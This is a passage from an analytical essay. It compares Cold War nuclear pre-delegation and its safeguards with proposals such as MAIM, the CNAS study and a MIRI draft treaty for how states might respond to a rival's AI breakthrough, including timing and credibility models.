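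- Arkhipov himself, in a talk in 1997, described the shock on the conning tower and said that a captain might have dived and assumed he was at war. He did not mention his own part.

Ellsberg gave Davies a more dramatic version, in which the captain and his second-in-command had both decided to fire and Arkhipov alone refused. According to Peace News, Orlov and two other officers from the boat all say that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while still submerged and then changed his mind. However, none of the three was on the conning tower, and neither was Ketov. Peace News also says Savitsky needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire. The National Security Archive (2022) expects more detail when Russia declassifies its files on the operation.

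In every account, Savitsky considered firing even though the hull had not been holed, as his reported instructions required. The need for other officers' agreement may have restrained him, but luck mattered too. Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be travelling on that boat, and in Ketov's account a crowded stairway gave him time to intervene. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the crisis, said "We're damn lucky to be here" when summing up a 2002 conference on it, according to the Arms Control Association.

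### Locks, second people and tighter orders

The best-known remedy is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Early links were little more than locks, while later ones could disable a weapon if someone tampered with it. American officials had worried about control in Europe for some time. In a declassified note reposted by OpEdNews, an official named Pender complained of a "feeling" that units in the field would use their weapons without waiting for the president. The declassified orders in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* cover links for weapons in NATO in June 1962, before the missile crisis, and for Minuteman, an American long-range missile, in August 1963. The project received the highest national priority in March 1963.

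A lock reduces readiness because the crew needs a code, which may be impossible to send after a surprise attack. The US Navy kept locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War and instead required several officers to act together. Air force officers also had reason to resist locks. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the Minuteman codes to all zeros so that the lock could not delay a launch. The air force has denied this.

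Locks also do little to restrain a commander with delegated authority, because such a commander must already have the codes. They would have stopped the major at Kunsan, but not Felt if he had the codes. Commanders may still have the codes after their authority is withdrawn. Blair says President Clinton quietly rolled back pre-delegation around 1993 but left the codes in military hands.

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, each able to recognise a wrong act by the other. No one can then launch a weapon alone. The rule needs more staff, and every extra person whose agreement is necessary may be dead, absent or unwilling when a legitimate order arrives. It also rules out nuclear weapons on single-seat fighters, because the pilot is alone in flight. Air Defense Command's *Nuclear Armament*, an official history,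 says that nuclear missiles had multiplied the command's ability to stop bombers many times over, so giving up such fighters would have seriously weakened its defences.

Tighter instructions cost nothing to introduce, but following them takes time. Under the 1964 rules, a commander under attack abroad might lose some of his forces while he tried to reach the president. The circling rule at Kunsan increased control but reduced readiness, because pilots who obeyed it would have turned back without attacking even if the base really had been destroyed. Instructions also depend on officers interpreting them as intended and obeying them, and the Kunsan commander did not expect all his pilots to obey.

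### Sagan's argument and the case for the system

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether good organisation or good luck explained why the Cold War passed without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental nuclear war. He compared two schools of thought. Researchers who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people did dangerous work for years with few serious failures, credited backup systems, constant training, a habit of learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly connected that the trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. He thought serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in such systems, even with careful staff.

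Sagan expected nuclear weapons to be a good case for the optimists, but came to think the evidence better supported Perrow. One of his examples was the 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs near Thule, Greenland. The air force had been flying bombers there to watch an early-warning radar station, so that headquarters could tell an attack on the station from a broken telephone line. If the crash had caused a nuclear explosion at the base, headquarters would have lost contact with both the station and the bomber, as it expected to in a Soviet attack. The flights had been added as a safeguard, but they created a new way for a false warning to occur.

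He also found that organisations hid their mistakes, which keeps the people in charge from correcting them. During the missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom air base in Montana broke safety rules by rigging their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own. Afterwards, people altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. The Soviet navy behaved similarly. According to the National Security Archive, the submarine commanders' draft report for their superiors did not mention the incident on B-59, and they tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years.

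Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations who debated Sagan in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), put more weight on the outcome. He argued that soldiers and governments take exceptional care of nuclear weapons because they know what the weapons do. Some of the evidence supports him: no pilot fired over Alaska, Pliyev obeyed, and Savitsky calmed down. Defenders of the system can also argue that it had several layers so that one could fail safely, so a near miss is evidence that the remaining layers worked.

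How well control held depends on what stopped each episode. In Cuba it was an order from the centre, which is how the system was designed to work. On B-59 it was partly a rule requiring consent and partly who happened to be on board. Over Alaska it was fuel and distance, including the limited range of the Soviet fighters. Only the order and the rule were part of the system's design, so Sagan seems to have the stronger case about how the system behaved in a crisis, though he has not shown how likely it was to fail.

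### What a record of zero can prove

Suppose delegated authority carried a fixed chance *p* each year of leading to an unauthorised nuclear launch, independent of other years. The probability of no such launch in 30 years, roughly the span from Eisenhower's authorisation to the late 1980s, would be (1 − *p*)³⁰.

| Chance of unauthorised use per year | Probability of 30 years without any |
|---|---|
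| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials with no event, the highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by *n*. For 30 years, that is about 10% a year. Thirty years without a failure are therefore good evidence against a 10% annual risk, but hardly any evidence against a 2% one, which most people would consider intolerable.

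Even this makes the record look better than it was, because the risk was concentrated in the few crises when forces were on alert and communications were under strain. If there were five serious crises (an illustrative number), getting through all five without a failure would be compatible with a risk of up to 45% per crisis. The record is also subject to survivorship bias. Ellsberg thinks that if Savitsky had fired, "we wouldn't be here", and if delegation had led to general war, few historians would have been left to record it.

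This arithmetic is compatible with both a high risk and a risk close to zero. Choosing between them requires looking at how the safeguards worked.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

Some of the causes of trouble in the Pacific and the Caribbean had little to do with the weapons being nuclear. Officers extended authority to the people who seemed to need it, read their instructions under stress, and kept mistakes to themselves. Officers in a cyber command with advance authority to disrupt a rival's AI project could do the same. Warnings could also be misunderstood. The notice explaining the practice charges near B-59 apparently never reached the submarine captains, and a rival's engineers and officers might similarly mistake a minor disruption of a data centre, intended as a warning, for the start of a war. The missing stop message also has a parallel, because software that has spread into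 a rival's networks may be hard to call back.

The strongest pressure to delegate authority downwards would be weaker in responding to a rival's AI breakthrough. Felt passed on his authority because his radios kept failing, a problem leaders would rarely face in this case. They would also probably have days or weeks to respond rather than minutes. Getting a second person's agreement or calling the president would therefore be much less risky than it was for an air defence pilot, so it would be harder to justify giving the authority to one officer.

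Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, would not work well for attacks on a rival's AI programme. They work because a nuclear weapon is a physical object that is hard to make and can have a lock built into it. A cyber weapon is mostly code and knowledge, which people can copy, though a government could keep central control of the secret access points that an operation needs. A kinetic attack on a data centre would probably use ordinary missiles or bombs, which do not have such locks, so control would depend on orders and discipline.

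Waltz's argument about care carries over least well to sabotage. Officers probably hesitated to use nuclear weapons because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and appalling. Sabotage that looks temporary and deniable would frighten them less, so an officer authorised to carry it out might act more quickly. Unauthorised sabotage could also go unnoticed or look like an ordinary technical failure, so a government could wrongly believe that none had occurred.

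## What has been proposed for answering a rival's AI breakthrough?

None of the main published proposals would give an officer the kind of authority over a rival's AI projects that Eisenhower gave his commanders over nuclear weapons. They consist of threats, plans and draft treaties, and some of them sound more automatic than they are. A scale of five grades, from the loosest arrangement to the tightest, makes them easier to compare:

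1. Discretion kept: leaders settle nothing beforehand and decide when the breakthrough comes.
2. Response planned: officials have worked out the options, and perhaps their order, but nobody has committed to using them.
3. Response promised: the government has told its rival that it will respond, though its leader can still break the promise.
4. Authority delegated: the government has pre-delegated the response to a subordinate.
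5. Response automatic: the government has set an automatic trigger.

Eisenhower's orders belong at grade 4, and the Soviet Perimeter system at 4 or 5, depending on how much choice its crew had. Standing authority has no grade of its own, because a government at any grade, including grade 1, can have legal permission to act.

### The reasoning behind MAIM

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. It starts from the fear that an intelligence recursion would give one state a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that rivals could not rely on that state's promises, so Russia, for instance, would not be reassured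 by American promises of peaceful use.

Rivals could also act against an advanced AI project. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Most of the laboratories have poor security, and a racing state would rather put its effort into the race than into better security. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage a rival's project rather than let it succeed.

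Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one state could get so far ahead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could change this quickly and that most of the leading AI companies are planning for one. They argue that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. This gives governments a good reason to prepare, but it is a weaker reason to expect an attack, because governments often prepare for dangers and then do not act on them. The critics also suspected that states might lack the foresight to take aggressive measures in time. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply rests largely on the assumption that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones.

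MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation, and Delaney treats the two separately in his essay. The prediction is that AI powers already live under MAIM, with no treaty or announcement, because each can sabotage the others and has reason to. The recommendation is that governments accept this and make their threats clearer and more orderly. A reader could accept the prediction and still think that announcing the threats would make matters worse. The prediction is also hard to test, since a state could sabotage a rival's project without the public learning of it.

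The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear strike. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja reject the criticism that MAIM lacks reliable retaliation. They also hold MAIM to a lower standard than MAD, which has helped prevent nuclear war for decades. MAIM only has to hold off the most dangerous AI projects for some years, until states can reach a verifiable agreement.

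### The ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe five kinds of action against a rival's AI project. The condition for moving up is mostly that the milder action has not worked:

| Rung | What the state does | When it might go further |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the rival is building | Once it knows enough to interfere |
| Covert sabotage | Degrades the project while hiding its own part | When secrecy limits what it can achieve |
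| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts the project in a way the rival will notice | When cyber measures fail |
| Kinetic attack | Physically destroys facilities such as data centres | Under dire circumstances |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI | No further rung |

They think kinetic attacks would probably be unnecessary. The ladder sets an order for escalation but gives little guidance on when a state should begin, since none of these conditions concerns how far the rival's AI has advanced. Espionage hardly counts as a beginning because intelligence agencies do it all the time, so the first real decision is whether to start covert sabotage.

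For that decision, Hendrycks and Khoja point to the intelligence recursion. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AIs on their own. Their view that the threshold does not need to be exact is one of the most disputed parts of the proposal.

They also see the lower rungs as a way to communicate. If a rival pursued superintelligence no matter what, other states would gradually step up their interference to show growing alarm and a willingness to go further. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it did so while refusing to negotiate or to open its laboratories, the others would have confirmation of its hostile intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not spell out these steps, but the remaining rungs are kinetic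 attack and broader hostilities.

This has two problems. First, a state that expects sabotage will protect its data centres whether or not it wants to dominate anyone, so better protection is poor evidence of hostility. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which requires better security at the same laboratories. Second, a state cannot use sabotage to express alarm if the rival takes it for an ordinary fault or blames somebody else. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, and perhaps it can, since a state might give up a project that keeps failing.

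### Measures meant to keep the ladder stable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang know that a ladder of attacks could lead to war, so they propose several safeguards. The simplest is for each government to know the order of the steps, and to know that the other knows it, so that neither mistakes a minor cyberattack for the start of a war. This may not be enough, because an explanation can fail to reach the officers who need it, as apparently happened with the American notice about practice charges in 1962.

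Another safeguard is to build data centres far from cities, so that a kinetic attack would kill fewer people. But this would also make an attack easier to order. The American nuclear rules of 1964 followed the same logic.

Inspection would address the weakest part of the scheme, its reliance on spies. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on where AI chips are located and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. An AI inspector could in principle read a laboratory's sensitive code and tell the inspecting state only whether the project kept to the rules. They describe the research on such methods as early but promising.

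The most ambitious safeguard is a joint off-switch, which would let governments halt a project without destroying it. It is only a sketch so far. Several governments might have to agree each time, or an inspector might have permission to halt the project alone. Engineers might even connect the switch to monitoring equipment that would automatically shut the machines down if it detected a forbidden type of training. A faulty sensor could then stop an innocent project, though that would be a much less serious mistake than bombing one.

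Governments have so far had little reason to let rivals into their most valuable laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would give them one, since a state might prefer inspection to constant interference. This is plausible, but a threatened state might instead hide its work, and they offer no evidence about which reaction is more likely.

### Who is coercing whom?

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". On this view, one state would decide alone how far another may take its own research and enforce that limit with threats.

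Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They say the pursuit of total dominance is unilateral and coercive, while the threat of sabotage is an attempt to keep some balance of power. They also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. They concede that few people see it that way now, but expect this to change as security officials grasp the stakes, and compare it to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

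The disagreement is about what makes a project a bid for dominance. If its owners plan to conquer their rivals, sabotage does look like self-defence. But Hendrycks and Khoja do not seem to require such a plan, because they think no rival could trust a state that claimed to be peaceful. Any state far enough ahead would then be a fair target, even if its companies only wanted to sell software. Because MAIM is mutual, the same argument would let China or Russia sabotage American laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja's evidence that companies expect a recursion comes from the heads of two American ones, Anthropic and OpenAI.

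MAIM's proponents also use the word "preemption" for what is mostly preventive action. They compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, which address a threat expected later rather than an imminent one. A rival's recursive self-improvement could perhaps be so fast and decisive that the threat was imminent, which would make the case for MAIM much stronger. But officials would have to be confident that AI would improve that quickly before acting, and until other governments agreed, a state that sabotaged a rival's laboratory would probably look like the aggressor. RAND's critique seems right about how the threat would work today, while the reply to it is more convincing for a later stage in which states had agreed on limits and inspections.

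The RAND paper also questions whether the threat would work at all. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Abecassis similarly argues that sabotage would not hurt a determined rival enough to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even if it fails to stop the race. They argue that a state that expects sabotage mainly in response to a recursion may choose a less dangerous method, and that it will have to spend money on protection either way. They also doubt that a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected sabotage. If only their more modest claim is true, MAIM would slow and steer AI projects but not reliably prevent superintelligence.

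### The CNAS study of August 2026

Jacob Stokes, who wrote *Superpowers and AGI*, is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific security programme at CNAS and worked on national security in the Obama administration. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and examines the choices the United States and China would face in four phases: while both pursue it, when one is close, when one has it, and when both do.

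Hendrycks and his co-authors describe threats in both directions, whereas Stokes writes about what Washington might do if China were ahead. His options include diplomacy and espionage, either to steal the technology or to learn enough to reverse engineer it. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him on the more forceful options. The United States could try to sabotage China's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and he thinks that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He considers kinetic attack the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation, and includes preventive strikes before China had AGI.

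Stokes recommends that officials consider whether such measures are feasible and prepare for the decision, although the headline makes this sound like a recommendation to bomb China. Only one of the nine recommendations in the CNAS summary concerns intervening to stop China, and that one is just to run a scenario exercise. He also explicitly declines to judge whether or when AGI will emerge, although TechRadar describes him as treating it as inevitable.

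He nevertheless wants concrete planning. Agencies would have to work out which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk that the strikes would lead to a general war. At an online event the week after publication, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Settling this beforehand would be useful, because officials who set the standard of proof during a crisis may set it to fit the evidence they have. He also urges the government to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the leading systems. He warns, however, that AGI might emerge gradually or out of sight. The four phases would then blur, and nobody could be certain when China was about to succeed.

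If Stokes is right that a state with AGI might struggle to turn it into power, a government has more time than the writers on MAIM suppose, and can prepare to catch up if China develops AGI first. Stokes recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology in that case, but he admits that American intelligence agencies have for decades not been organised to steal technological secrets.

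The exercise he asks for would resemble a series that RAND already runs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on sessions in which participants, led by a simulated national security adviser, had to respond to an AI crisis. Participants who saw an advantage in being first wanted a response that bypassed normal government procedure. Role-players risk nothing by cutting corners, so the sessions show only that people quickly come to want speed once they believe in a first-mover advantage. They provide little evidence about whether a real president would act on that wish.

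Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. The strikes had nothing to do with stopping an AI breakthrough, so they show that data centres are vulnerable to missiles but not how a nuclear-armed state would respond to losing one. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that strikes on Chinese data centres could start a shooting war between nuclear powers. He thought it reckless to attack them for what they might do in the future.

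### The response in the Chinese press

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published a commentary that called the study highly inflammatory and compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. The commentary stressed how close CNAS is to the American government. Kurt Campbell, who co-founded CNAS in 2007, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and the commentary warned that such ideas could become official policy when think-tank staff take government jobs. It argued that the global digital order would collapse if one country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

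The Global Times commentary also took Stokes's remark about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. In fact he was comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which earlier officials had to understand technically before they could make policy about them. Readers in China were therefore likely to see a study of options as closer to a statement of American intentions than it was. Publishing an official escalation ladder might cause more misunderstanding than this think-tank report did, although an official text could at least say which steps were only possibilities.

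The piece is a newspaper's opinion, and a government might react quite differently. It said that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed, but it did not specify what the United States must not do or how China would respond. It did propose open international cooperation on AI.

### Enforcement under a treaty

Other writers would include the use of force in an agreement. The most detailed text is a draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Members would limit the size of AI training runs and put large collections of AI chips under monitoring. If credible evidence showed that someone was building superintelligence or was about to, the treaty would permit "protective actions", up to and including military force, even against states that had never joined.

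Under the draft, protective actions have to be necessary and proportionate, and sanctions and other milder measures should come first unless there is no time for them. Members also agree not to treat a justified action as aggression or retaliate for it. This promise is meant to reduce the risk that a limited strike starts a war, but it would not bind a non-member whose data centre was destroyed.

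The treaty would give governments advance authority to act, but it would not let any officer act without the approval of his own leaders. Members would be allowed but not required to use force, so a government could look at the evidence and stay out. In the terms used here, the treaty is a standing authority. Governments would be most likely to invoke its emergency exception after a sudden breakthrough, when the evidence might be thin and milder measures too slow.

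The MIRI researchers start with an agreement and add force to protect it. Hendrycks and Khoja start instead with MAIM, which relies on each state's own ability to sabotage and could grow into a system of international verification. They argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt to development unless they could detect cheating and stop it. Both approaches would end with inspectors backed by a threat, but under MAIM states would face the threat before they had agreed on any rules.

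### How far each proposal goes

| Proposal | Highest grade | Who decides in the actual case |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM as a prediction | Discretion kept | Each government, for its own reasons |
| MAIM as a recommendation | Response promised | The government, rung by rung |
| CNAS study | Response planned | The US government, after weighing the risk of war |
| MIRI draft treaty | Response planned, with standing authority | Each member government |

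MAIM is the hardest to place because it predicts what leaders would choose, in language that sounds like an automatic trigger. The word "assured" suggests a response that nobody could prevent, and Hendrycks and Khoja write that superintelligence projects "are disrupted whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats". As advice, MAIM reaches grade 3 because it recommends that governments announce which activities would bring more severe sabotage. That commitment is loose, since MAIM's advocates also defend strategic ambiguity.

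The MIRI draft could arguably be graded higher too, because a published treaty that allows force against anyone building superintelligence serves as a warning to every laboratory in the world. It stays at grade 2 because it only permits its members to act. If a future version required them to act, it would become a promise, though each government would still give its own orders.

To turn one of these proposals into pre-delegation, a government would have to specify what Eisenhower and his advisers spent two years arguing about: which officers could act, what evidence they would need, and which rungs of the ladder they could use before they had to call the president.

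## What would a state gain by deciding in advance?

Eisenhower and his advisers thought delegated authority was worth two years of work on their orders. A government that did the same for AI would hope to gain time, by acting sooner after a rival's breakthrough, and credibility, by persuading the rival beforehand that it would act at all, though it could easily gain only one of these.

### The ten days that delegation saves

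Deciding in advance would save the time a leader takes to choose and authorise a response. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's laboratory begins an intelligence recursion on day 0. Analysts take 30 days to detect it and another 14 to assess it. The leader takes 10 days to decide on a response and authorise it, and officers take 2 days to carry it out, so the response comes on day 56. If the leader had already delegated the authority, the response would come on day 46.

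At some point the breakthrough becomes irreversible, and sabotage could no longer stop the rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. By then, copies of the new AI might be running in places that nobody outside the project knows about. Delegation changes the outcome only if the breakthrough becomes irreversible between day 46 and day 56. If it happens earlier, the state responds too late with or without delegation, and if it happens later, the state responds in time either way.

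The chance that delegation makes the difference depends on how fast a recursion runs. As a rough model, suppose a breakthrough that is still reversible has the same chance of becoming irreversible each day. If the median time until it becomes irreversible is *m* days, the chance that sabotage could still work after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*m*). Delegation makes the difference if sabotage would work on day 46 but not on day 56, and the chance of this is 2^(−46/*m*) − 2^(−56/*m*).

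| Median time until irreversible | Too late even with delegation | Delegation makes the difference | In time even without delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 5 weeks | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| 6 months | 16% | 3% | 81% |
| 1 year | 8% | 2% | 90% |

Whatever the median, the chance that delegation matters is at most about 7%. The model is crude, because a recursion would probably build up over time rather than become irreversible on its first day. Delegation would be worth far more if intelligence agencies had reason to expect the critical moment around day 50. But agencies that knew this could also tell the leader to decide within a day or two.

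Advocates of delegation could answer that ten days matter even when both responses would be in time. At the tenfold pace that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine, a rival would make about a hundred days' worth of ordinary progress while the leader deliberated. Its project would be further along, and perhaps better defended, by the time of the sabotage. This seems the better argument for delegation, but it assumes that the recursion is already running at full speed.

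Detection and assessment take up 44 of the 56 days, and delegation shortens neither. The assessment could easily take longer than 14 days. Iskander Rehman, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, describes the first Soviet atomic test in an essay for the Modern War Institute. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters, yet some senior American officials refused to believe that their country had lost its monopoly until they saw more evidence. Rehman expects no evidence as clear as those filters when the first superintelligence appears. An officer with delegated authority might also take longer over the evidence than a president's advisers would, because the officer would be blamed for a mistake.

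### Days to weeks, or months to years?

Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with David Abecassis of MIRI about how much time a rival would have. They describe him as arguing that a recursion could be over in days to weeks, before anyone could respond. They reply that, in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis writes that others find it plausible that a recursion would be too quick for a rival to identify and answer. His own objection is that a state that waits until a rival has deployed AI systems capable of a recursion is reacting as late as possible, so a small mistake about timing could be fatal. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this. If a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, they would have states agree on earlier red lines and use inspections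 to check compliance.

Neither estimate is a good argument for delegation. If a recursion took days to weeks, it would be over before the analysts in the example detected it on day 30. If it took six months, the leader could deliberate for ten days and still have time to act. The ten days would matter most for a recursion of about seven or eight weeks, which is at the very short end of Hendrycks and Khoja's range. Errors in the other steps could shift the critical ten days.

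Delaney also points out that if progress is very fast, China may not notice an American breakthrough in time, but if progress is too slow, the United States may never get a decisive strategic advantage. The reason for sabotage is therefore weaker in the slow scenarios, which give a leader the most time. Delaney thinks the likely timescale is in between, at months to years. He allows that a large algorithmic discovery could cause a sudden jump, though this would surprise him after years of fairly steady progress.

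Research published in 2026 offers more evidence on whether a recursion is coming than on how long it would last. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. They report that many leading researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technology, because it will automate AI research. Christiano's more recent forecast of much faster gains within a year or two also concerns when the acceleration would begin.

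Nobody is known to have run a full recursion or measured how long one takes, so officials cannot know whether their own ten days would fall within that time.

### Why giving up a choice can strengthen a threat

Deciding in advance makes a threat more credible, however long the window for responding is. If the United States threatened to bomb a Chinese data centre, Chinese leaders might reason that an American president would hesitate, because the attack could start a war between nuclear powers. The economist Thomas Schelling worked on the same problem for nuclear threats in the 1960s. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains his answer with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Both would rather swerve than crash, so neither can convincingly promise to keep going. But if one driver visibly throws the steering wheel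 out of the car, that driver can no longer swerve, and the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

A leader can give up some control in similar ways. One is to make a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. Another is to delegate authority to officers, so that the adversary has to consider people who may be less worried about the consequences. An automatic trigger gives up the most control.

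Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described the extreme case in 1960. His doomsday machine could kill everyone on Earth and was connected to a computer that would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Because the response was automatic, an enemy could not hope that the president would lose his nerve. The machine would be a terrifying and certain deterrent, but Kahn did not want anyone to build it, because a single malfunction would kill everyone. The Soviet Perimeter system was similar but much milder, and it probably kept a human crew.

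Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more believable. In 2023 they asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Everyone first read a vague threat, and then an explicit threat of a nuclear strike from Vladimir Putin. Half were told that Putin would give the final order, and half that a computer would. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35% after the vague threat to 56% after the explicit one. On average, participants put the probability about 12 percentage points higher when a computer had control than when Putin did.

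Automation had a less consistent effect in two later surveys, of about 1,060 adults and 117 members of parliament, which no longer spelled out that a computer would make the final decision. The researchers also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and that the automated system was switched on. A real government would seldom be so sure about a rival's secret software. Explicit threats also had a drawback for the country making them, since the British public came to see Russia as more dangerous and became more willing to support higher military spending.

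### Believing the threat may not be enough

The RAND critics and Abecassis objected that a sabotaged rival would lose little more than its project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project costs 100 and success would be worth 1,000. If *p* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, the rival can expect to gain (1 − *p*) × 1,000 − 100, which is positive only if *p* is below 90%.

The chance that the rival is stopped is the chance that the threatening state acts multiplied by the chance that its sabotage works. An automatic trigger could make the first almost certain but would not change the second. If sabotage works four times out of five, the rival still gains 100 on average, even if it is sure that an attack will come.

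Abecassis gives reasons to doubt that sabotage would work so often. Developers who notice interference can go back to an earlier saved version of their model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the exercises he has seen, players used spying, cyberattacks and even strikes without halting AI development, though he admits the sample is small. He also thinks a cautious government might give up a project at lower odds than the arithmetic implies, to avoid losing a huge investment or starting a war. This is a fair point in MAIM's favour, and could be decisive if the prize looked less than total.

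A commitment would also add the most credibility to the threats leaders would least want to delegate. States already spy on and hack each other, so a rival would readily believe they would do the same to an AI laboratory. The rival has much more reason to doubt a threat of kinetic attack. To make that threat credible in Schelling's way, a leader would have to let an officer or a machine start what could become a nuclear war.

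### A secret delegation deters nobody

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it, so the machine ends the world without having deterred anyone. Eisenhower's general instructions to his commanders could speed up a response, but they had a similar weakness as a deterrent, because Soviet leaders could not fear orders they had never heard of. At most, they could guess that such orders existed or read General Partridge's comments to a magazine about air defence.

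In April 1990, Saddam Hussein told visiting American senators that if Israel dropped an atomic bomb on an Iraqi city and commanders received no orders from above, they were to fire chemical weapons at Israel (Sagan 2000, *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*). Evidence that United Nations inspectors collected after the 1991 Gulf War suggests that only a special missile unit may have had this authority. Public statements about delegation can therefore exaggerate it, and a rival has to guess how much to believe.

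Delegation could have gone wrong in the same war. When American aircraft blew up an ammunition store near Basra in January 1991, the explosion was so large that both the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. An Iraqi officer with delegated authority might have wondered the same thing but would have had no way to check with Washington.

North Korea has also made its threat public. Rehman quotes its 2022 statement that if an attack endangers its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". Outsiders cannot tell whether the statement describes a machine or standing orders for officers, or is only a threat.

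Announcing a delegation would be harder in the case of AI. If a government published the evidence that would allow its cyber command to act, the rival would know what to hide. Covert sabotage also works better when the target does not expect it. A government could announce that the authority existed without giving the details, but the rival would have to take the government's word.

### The commitment trap

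Public threats can also bind the leader who makes them. Sagan argues that a president's threat to retaliate creates a commitment rather than just reporting one. If deterrence fails, the president may feel forced to carry out an action he would otherwise have rejected, to protect his own reputation and his country's. Sagan calls this the "commitment trap". The threat strengthens deterrence by making the president more likely to act, which also makes it more dangerous.

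His main example is Cuba. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned publicly that the gravest issues would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles on the island. The warning came too late because Moscow had already decided to send them. When American officials discovered the missiles in October, Kennedy told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Because he had said the opposite, he believed that doing nothing would increase the risks. He then made a similar threat, declaring that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba with a full retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union. This might have discouraged a deliberate launch, but it would also have increased the pressure on him to retaliate after an accidental one.

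A red line against recursion could fail in the same way. A laboratory might already be close to crossing the line when the government announced it, and the leader would then have to choose between ordering sabotage on doubtful evidence and looking weak.

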